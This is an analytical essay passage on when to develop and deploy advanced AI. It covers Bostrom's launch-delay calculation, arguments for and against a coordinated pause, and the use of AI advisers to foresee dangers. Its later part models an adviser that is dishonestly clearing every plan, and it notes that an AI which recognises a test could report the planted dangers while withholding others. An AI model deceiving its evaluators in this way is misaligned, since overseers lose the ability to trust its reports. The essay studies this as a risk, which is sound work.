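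The choice is usually about when to launch, not whether to. The reasoning behind that choice can also be put simply. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Suppose the risk of launching today is 10%, and somebody wants to give a randomly chosen living person the best chance of surviving until a successful launch. Launching now gives that person a 90% chance. Waiting a year is better only if the new risk, r, satisfies

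(1 − r) × 0.9925 > 0.9,

which means that r has to be below about 9.3%.

If a year of safety research removed a tenth of the whole risk, r would be 9% and people should wait. But suppose 3 of the 10 percentage points come from unforeseen dangers, which the research doesn't reduce. The other 7 points would fall to 6.3, for a total of 9.3%, and people would gain almost nothing by waiting the year. In this calculation, a larger unforeseen risk weakens the case for delay, unless waiting reduces that risk too. People who want to delay because of unforeseen dangers therefore need to show that waiting would reduce those dangers in particular.

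Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, or, in his words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A late pause would let researchers study the actual system, but they would have to keep it contained while it may already be able to discover things they cannot recognise. Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

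How long a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and he stresses that he left out the goal of minimising existential risk, along with other factors that would matter to an overall judgment. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. If another 100 billion people would be born if humanity survived, it also saves an average of a billion of them, so a much longer delay would be worthwhile. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing ahead, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

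Delay might also leave people exposed to dangers that a superintelligence could avert. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, cites engineered viruses, asteroids and runaway climate change as examples. Asteroids are a weak reason to hurry, since our species' long survival shows that natural extinction is very unlikely in any one century. Engineered viruses are a better reason, but AI well short of superintelligence may be enough to design vaccines against them. Miotti's ban would allow such systems, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would stop the research that improves them.

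### Rivals who keep building

If one developer stops, another may make the same discovery a few months later. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. An American halt that China ignored would therefore delay the discovery by about a year at most, if Chinese developers kept their present pace. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build the technology first.

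This is a good objection to stopping alone, but it does not show that stopping together would be a mistake. Miotti wants any American ban to come with agreements with other countries and efforts to deter those that refuse. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would not, his real reasons for opposing one must be the benefits he expects and his belief that companies can build AI safely.

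The measures that would make a slowdown safer for America also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, therefore described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Each government would have to believe that the other was giving something up. Neither has much reason to believe this when nobody can describe the danger, particularly if it suspects its rival of exaggerating.

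*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to act without waiting for another warning, but a shared scare may be what is most likely to bring them together. That is discouraging for anyone who thinks governments will not wait for each other. Pacing has the same weakness, though it requires less of each government and could begin with a few companies.

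### Asking an AI what to fear

If people cannot foresee what a superintelligence might invent, an AI they trust might be able to. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could solve many of the problems that rapid progress will bring, but they warn against relying on it for all of them. Some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence can help. Some solutions take a long time to put in place, and others are possible only before it arrives. For example, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows which will become the most powerful, but a country that already had the most power would have little reason to agree.

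By these standards, people could wait to ask an AI for help with a weapon that has to be built in a large factory, because the AI could warn them after someone had the idea but before the weapon existed. Waiting would not work for a weapon that spreads by itself, because if the AI arrived at the same time as the weapon, its advice about what to buy would come too late.

The adviser also has to be nearly as inventive as the system it is supposed to anticipate. People might have to build a superintelligence to learn what only a superintelligence could discover. There are two partial solutions. A weaker AI might spot a problem in a stronger one's plan, since recognising a danger is often easier than inventing it. Developers could also build a system that is far better than people in one field, such as toxicology, but has no wider abilities. Neither approach would work well against a plan that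 combined several fields or relied on facts the weaker system did not know.

Even a loyal adviser would create a risk, because a detailed warning about a new weapon also describes the weapon. The researchers who used AI to redesign toxic proteins spent ten months distributing a patch before they published. Anyone who asked an AI for every undiscovered way to kill a million people would have to keep the answer secret for much longer. Asking which protections are missing would be safer, but a good enough answer would still point towards the weapon.

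Yudkowsky and Soares object that people could not trust the adviser. Writing about AI that helps with alignment, they argue that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to rely on, and that people could not tell its good proposals from bad ones. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out systems capable enough to offer useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

We need to trust an AI much less to use its warnings than to rely on its reassurances. If an AI reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can check the report without knowing anything about the AI's goals, as reviewers did with the flaws Claude Mythos Preview reported. But if the AI says a plan is harmless, the engineer may have nothing to check.

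Suppose one plan in ten hides a catastrophic danger. An honest adviser misses a tenth of these dangers and never raises a false alarm. After it clears a plan, the chance of a hidden danger is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the adviser is dishonest and clears everything. The chance of a hidden danger in a plan it clears rises to

0.1 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) / (0.1 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) + 0.9) ≈ 3.0%.

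Asking more copies of the same AI hardly helps. The copies would all be honest or all be dishonest, so the figure could not fall below about 2.2%, even if honest copies made independent mistakes and enough of them together would therefore catch every danger. Asking AIs from different developers would help more, unless similar training had given them all the same fault.

A planner could therefore start using AI to look for dangers before anyone knows whether it is trustworthy, as long as people can safely check what it finds. The planner would need much better evidence about the AI before treating its failure to report a danger as a reason to build something more powerful. Slowing development could give researchers time to gather some of that evidence, for instance by hiding known dangers in plans and seeing whether the AI reports them. However, an AI that recognised the test could report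 those dangers and withhold others.
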